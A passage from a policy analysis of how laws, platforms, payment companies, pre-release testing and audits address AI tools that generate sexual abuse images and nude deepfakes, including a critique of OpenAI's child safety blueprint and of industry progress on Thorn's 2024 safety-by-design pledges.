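The fines may also be less of a threat to small companies than they look. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Large companies face whichever is higher, but Jarovsky points out that small and medium-sized ones face whichever is lower. An undressing app with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000, which would hurt it less than losing access to customers.

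Enforcement will be uneven at first. The week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it. No date had been set for a vote on Belgium's draft law. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

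IWF wants the EU to go further and make it a crime to create or possess models tuned to produce CSAM. *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) proposes doing this through a revised Child Sexual Abuse Directive, which legislators were still negotiating in March. The offence would cover home users, whom the AI Act leaves out.

### British and American measures

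Britain's Crime and Policing Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying tools made specifically for abuse. Once the offence comes into force, police will be able to use it against someone who has such a tool but has deleted the pictures or hasn't made any yet. It won't cover an ordinary image model downloaded for lawful use.

The Online Safety Act, under which Ofcom is investigating X, treats an AI image posted on a social network like any other post. According to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, the Act doesn't cover chatbots that let a user talk only to the chatbot, don't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. That exclusion wouldn't apply to an undressing app that produces pornography, but a model running on a home computer isn't an online service. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left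 to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

The main American measure is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. It makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person, including AI fakes, without their consent, and has special provisions for images of minors. Since May 2026, platforms must let people report such images, and must remove them and any copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal duty covers deepfakes as well as photographs, according to a text by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, published in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026).

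For a girl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude, this may be more useful than a CSAM law. She doesn't have to persuade anyone that the picture is obscene or wait for the police to find out who made it. But she has to know that the picture exists and where it is, and she may not know if her classmates share it in a private chat. The Act also doesn't stop an app from making the picture.

Newsroom America (2026) reported that the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how to report a platform that misses the removal deadline. Neither step shows how often platforms comply. A count of requests, removals and missed deadlines would be more informative.

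Minnesota has a law against "nudification" that targets the technology itself. xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), writing on Techdirt, condemns both the apps and Grok but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". A tool that can undress someone in an image can usually do many lawful things too, so a careless ban may restrict protected expression. The European rules reduce that problem by exempting consensual images, cartoons and general-purpose systems with adequate safeguards. An American legislature could adopt the same exemptions, though the First Amendment might require further limits.

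### Hosts, app stores and payment companies

Companies that connect a tool's maker with its users can act without waiting for a prosecution. On the first day of the EU ban, the Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how undressing apps reach people through their services and what they are doing about it. The Commission says app stores are often the main way users get these apps. The requests do not accuse the companies of anything, but they put pressure on a few large companies that can remove an app from millions of phones at once.

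Sites that host models for download, which Thorn's standard covers and the blueprint doesn't, are in a similar position. A host can fairly easily remove a model whose description advertises abuse. An abusive model with an innocent description is harder to identify, because the host may have to test it, which carries legal risks. Users can also upload a removed model to another site.

Payment companies can put pressure on services that charge money by refusing to process their payments. In Britain, a court can order them to do so, but only in serious cases and after a regulator applies. Companies can act faster voluntarily, but with less accountability, because they can cut off a lawful business without explaining why. Cutting off payments has no effect on a free model, so it is more promising against undressing apps, which need customers, than against offenders who already have the models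 they want.

### Testing before release

Britain's planned scheme would allow tests but not require them, and the IWF wants them to be compulsory before release. Helen Rance of the National Crime Agency, which leads British work against serious crime, says police and their partners arrest nearly 1,000 people a month over online child sexual abuse. She says they can't tackle AI-generated material alone and wants industry to stop the harm at its source.

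The main argument against a broad testing requirement is that it could reduce the benefits of open models. Universities can study how these models work, and small companies can build on them without a large developer's permission. Hospitals and police units can use them to process private records without sending the records to a supplier. If only the largest companies could afford the testing, the public would lose some of these benefits, and offenders would still have the older models.

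But the case for testing is stronger for open models than for hosted ones, because a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. It can take down its own copy and ask other sites to do the same. When a fault appears in a hosted model, the company can restrict the model for everyone, as xAI did, though imperfectly, within weeks.

An open model also needs a different test, because finding that it refuses a prohibited request is of limited value if users can remove the refusal. Testers should assume that people will attack the safeguards and assess what the model could do without them. Thorn's check of whether a model can produce both adult nudity and pictures of children suits this purpose. The check doesn't account for safeguards, but that matters much less for an open model. If a model can produce both, its developer could remove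 one of the two abilities before release or offer the model only through its own service.

Such a test would make an open model harder to misuse and leave fewer people able to do so, though somebody might later train the missing ability back in. To protect small developers, a government could limit the requirement to models that produce realistic images or video of people, and pay a public body to run the tests.

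European law already accepts that testers may need to generate illegal material, but it protects them only where national law provides a defence, so protection may differ between countries. In the United States, testers would need a safe harbor before they could do this work.

Testing rules cannot affect models already in circulation, which offenders can keep using as long as they find the results good enough.

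## Checking whether companies keep voluntary commitments

Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown welcomed the blueprint in its foreword. They asked for specific commitments and said that industry must be willing to be "held accountable against them". OpenAI doesn't explain how anyone would hold companies accountable. The blueprint has no deadlines or targets for checking progress. It calls for "audited AI systems" but doesn't say who should audit them. Near the end, it calls for "periodic evaluation" of reporting and prevention, without naming an evaluator or promising to publish the results.

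### Criticism of the blueprint

Fairplay, a US children's nonprofit, sharply criticized the blueprint on the day of its release. In its *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), Fairplay's head, Josh Golin, accused OpenAI of offering "half-measures" to quiet public outrage. He said the company had failed to deal with other harms its products can cause children, including unhealthy attachment to chatbots, sexual roleplay with them, suicide and violence against others.

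The blueprint deals with people who misuse AI against children, and hardly covers the harm that the product itself might do to a child who uses it. This criticism is partly about scope, since a paper on sexual exploitation needn't cover suicide. But OpenAI chose the much broader title *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI*, and sexual roleplay between a chatbot and a child is close to the paper's subject.

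By March 2026, at least seven families had already sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was linked to teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* reports that Meta and Google had recently suffered major court losses over child safety, so OpenAI had reason to worry about its own cases.

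OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered Fairplay directly, but it covers many of these harms elsewhere. In November 2025 it published a Teen Safety Blueprint on how AI should treat users under 18. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) lists that blueprint alongside parental controls, age prediction, and rules against engaging romantically with teenagers or encouraging them to depend emotionally on ChatGPT. Golin's charge is therefore a fair criticism of the April paper, but less so of the company as a whole.

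Golin had rejected this kind of answer before. When OpenAI announced a teen version of ChatGPT in September 2025, he said that the teen label did not make it safe and that OpenAI shouldn't aim ChatGPT at minors until it had proved the product safe (Fairplay (2025)). The Youth AI Safety Institute's "Unacceptable Risk" rating in October 2026 partly supports his view, because the testers found failures in a product that already had rules for teenagers.

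### OpenAI's part in California's laws

Golin also told OpenAI to "get out of the way" of state bills that would hold it accountable. In 2025, lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed a California bill on chatbots and children, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that October. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*, OpenAI and the bill's co-sponsor, Common Sense Media, then put forward rival ballot measures, which they merged in January 2026 as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

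Common Sense Media (2026) called the Act the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country. It would have required companies to use age checks and give parents control over their children's use of AI. Companies would also have had to undergo independent audits, and the results would have gone to the state attorney general, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*.

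Other child-safety groups said the ballot measure would shield technology companies from accountability (LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*). In March, EPIC and a coalition of advocates asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, partly because it would limit families' ability to sue. OpenAI stood to gain from that limit because it was defending such lawsuits at the time.

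The campaign's funding also caused a dispute. OpenAI pledged $10 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* reports that people involved in the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition were surprised to learn who was paying for it. The word "secret" in the IBTimes UK title is a little too strong, because a state filing that OpenAI (2026) signed on 22 January lists the coalition as "sponsored by OpenAI". But a small charity asked for support shouldn't have to search state filings to find out who is funding the campaign.

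On 31 August, OpenAI urged Newsom to sign Senate Bill 1119. O'Leary says the bill requires AI companies to determine users' ages, assess risks before offering a product to young people, and undergo independent audits. On 10 September, Newsom signed 13 child-safety laws (LAist, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*, 2026). SB 1119 was probably among them. The new laws include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026).

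Within a year, OpenAI went from opposing one California bill to supporting another that includes outside audits. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have wanted to shape rules that were coming anyway. Its support for the bill fits either explanation, so its conduct under the law will be better evidence of which is right.

### How the 2024 pledges fared

Thorn's safety-by-design principles are the closest precedent for the blueprint. OpenAI and nine other companies adopted them in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), and an eleventh, the image-generation company Invoke, joined in July. All of them promised to publish their progress. According to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, Thorn and its partner recommended quarterly reports to every company, but only Invoke, Civitai and Metaphysic agreed. Thorn (2025) later moved to annual reports for every company that chooses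 to take part.

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) is the first annual report and covers the year to April 2025. It states that the companies supplied the information and that Thorn did not audit it. It compares promises with practice only for companies that agreed to the comparison, and it lists gaps for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI. OpenAI described its work under all nine principles but gave no figures for the effects, and the report has no gap analysis for it. The companies that allowed the closest look therefore look worst, which gives companies a reason to refuse the comparison.

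Some gaps remained open for months. In July 2024, Civitai was not testing other people's models before hosting them or checking files against verified lists of CSAM hashes. In October it reported no new progress and cited other priorities. By April 2025 it had begun scanning finished images but was still doing neither of the other checks. Invoke had three gaps in October 2024, including no check for known CSAM in user uploads, and all three remained open in April 2025. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, had held only two trial runs of red-teaming.

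Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) describes hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts and millions of warnings as "real wins" in its summary of the year. Those numbers show that companies acted, but they don't measure how well the safeguards worked. Civitai detected 338,292 prompts that broke its rules on child exploitation, but nobody knows how many it missed. Invoke said it hadn't found any abusive prompts that its monitoring had missed, but it had little chance of finding one because it wasn't scanning the finished images.

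One of Invoke's statements can be compared with outside evidence. Invoke told Thorn that its moderators made sure reports to NCMEC supplied "all of the correct parameters", but none of the reports it sent in 2025 had a usable location. The statement and the 2025 reports cover periods that overlap by only a few months, and Invoke may have meant only the fields about AI. Even so, a reader of Invoke's entry in the progress report would not have known how little police could do with its reports.

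Thorn is also not fully independent of the companies. It supplies detection software to OpenAI and Amazon, and Amazon gives it cloud-computing credits. Still, it deserves recognition for reporting gaps, and it concluded from the first year that third-party evaluation matters. No second annual progress report appears to be public. Thorn has also been leading work on an international standard that outside auditors could eventually use to assess companies. The group drafting the standard voted in September 2025 to send it to ballot.

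### Figures that outsiders could check

A useful check measures a result that someone other than the company can verify. The table lists at least one suggested check for each group of recommendations in the blueprint.

| Group | What to check for each company | What is public in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State and federal law | Every child-safety bill or ballot measure it supports, opposes or pays for | Scattered state filings and the company's own announcements |
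| Reporting | Share of its CyberTipline reports with a usable location | Figures for some of the worst performers in 2025 |
| Reporting | Time from detecting an urgent case to reporting it | No regular figures |
| Safeguards | Share of the AI-generated files it reports that it labels as AI | Only a combined figure for all companies, about 7% for 2023 to 2025 |
| Safeguards | Recall of its CSAM classifier by children's age, race and sex | OpenAI's figures only |

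The first check is included because only legislators can enact the blueprint's legal proposals, but a company can disclose which laws it is trying to pass or stop. A single public page listing OpenAI's positions and payments would have prevented most of the trouble over the California coalition.

NCMEC could publish the share of reports with a usable location for every large company, because it already works this out when it routes the reports. OpenAI's absence from the list of poor reporters shows only that at least half of its reports contained enough information, which is a low bar for a company that wants to set the standard. NCMEC also has ties to the industry. Amazon sits on its board and gives it millions of dollars in cloud credits, though NCMEC has still criticised Amazon's reports in public.

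Time to escalate would be a new measure, but companies can measure something like it. Amazon says that in 2025 it acted on notices from hotlines in an average of 1.22 days. For urgent cases, an average would hide the worst delays, so companies should also publish how long the slowest few per cent took.

Companies could manipulate some of these figures. A company could easily raise the share of its reports that include a location by not reporting users whose location is unknown, so the share is meaningful only alongside the total number of reports. A company that chooses its own threshold and test images can also produce almost any recall figure, which is another reason for shared, independent tests.

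Publishing results can help even when they are embarrassing. OpenAI's card revealed the gap in how well its classifier detects abuse of Black children. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that greater transparency reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition. OpenAI can be judged by whether its next card shows a smaller gap.

### Four means of enforcement

| Means | Must the company answer? | Who checks the answer? | Main weakness |
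|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | No | Usually nobody | The company picks the figures |
| Compulsory questions from a regulator | Yes | The regulator | Few regulators have the power |
| Investigation or lawsuit by a state attorney general | Yes, if the demand is lawful | Investigators, then a court | It is slow and usually follows the harm |
| Duty in a statute, with audits | Yes | An auditor or regulator | It covers only what the statute lists |

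Transparency reports take little effort to produce and can reveal a lot. The public learned how many of Amazon's training-data reports were wrong when Amazon published the figure after a news investigation. A company under less pressure could have left the number out.

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can use the Online Safety Act 2021 to order companies to explain how they are dealing with child abuse material, then publish the answers side by side. Answers published in 2022 showed that Snap took an average of four minutes to respond to users' reports of child sexual exploitation, while Microsoft took two days. In 2023 the commissioner fined X A$610,500 for leaving questions unanswered, including one about how quickly it responded to such reports. X fought the case in court instead of paying. In 2025 the commissioner sent similar orders to several AI companion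 services.

The Australian method suits the figures in the table above because every company has to answer the same questions and can be penalized for not answering. It doesn't set a minimum standard, though, so a company with poor safeguards complies with the notice if it describes them completely and truthfully. Senator Grassley's inquiry in the United States worked in a similar way, and eight companies changed how they report. But the inquiry depended on one senator's interest, and nobody is required to repeat the questions next year.

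State attorneys general can act on a voluntary promise if it is false, because consumer-protection laws generally prohibit companies from deceiving the public. New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023, partly for allegedly misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children. His investigators had set up accounts posing as children, so the state didn't have to rely on Meta's own description of its platforms.

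This kind of enforcement depends heavily on how a promise is worded. If OpenAI's 2025 statement that it reported every user who tried to generate or upload CSAM were false, an attorney general could try to prove it. Nobody could prove that a company had broken a recommendation that it "should" bundle its reports "where feasible". Because every precise promise creates a legal risk, companies also have a reason to stay vague. Jackson and Brown are in an awkward position because they run a task force with OpenAI, which they could also investigate as attorneys general.

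A statute avoids the problem because the duty doesn't depend on what a company chose to promise. Mistral AI's answers to Portnoff and Simpson show that a law can influence a company much more than a voluntary commitment. Asked about the voluntary commitments it had made a year earlier, the company said it was waiting for the final details of the EU AI Act before it added child-safety information to its model documentation and settled its system for red-teaming.

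But a statute has to cover the right conduct, and SB 1119 is about young people as users. An auditor might therefore check whether ChatGPT protects a 15-year-old from sexual content without checking whether an adult can use it to make abuse images. European law comes closer to the blueprint's subject, but even a regulator that can impose large fines can be slow, as Britain's Ofcom showed in its nine months without a finding on illegal content in the Grok case.

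Congress could improve reporting a lot with one small change. Providers now decide what to include in a report, but Congress could require a few basic details, such as an IP address with an exact time, whenever the company already has them. This wouldn't order anyone to search private files, so it should avoid most of the constitutional difficulty with compulsory scanning. NCMEC could also see from the reports which companies were complying.
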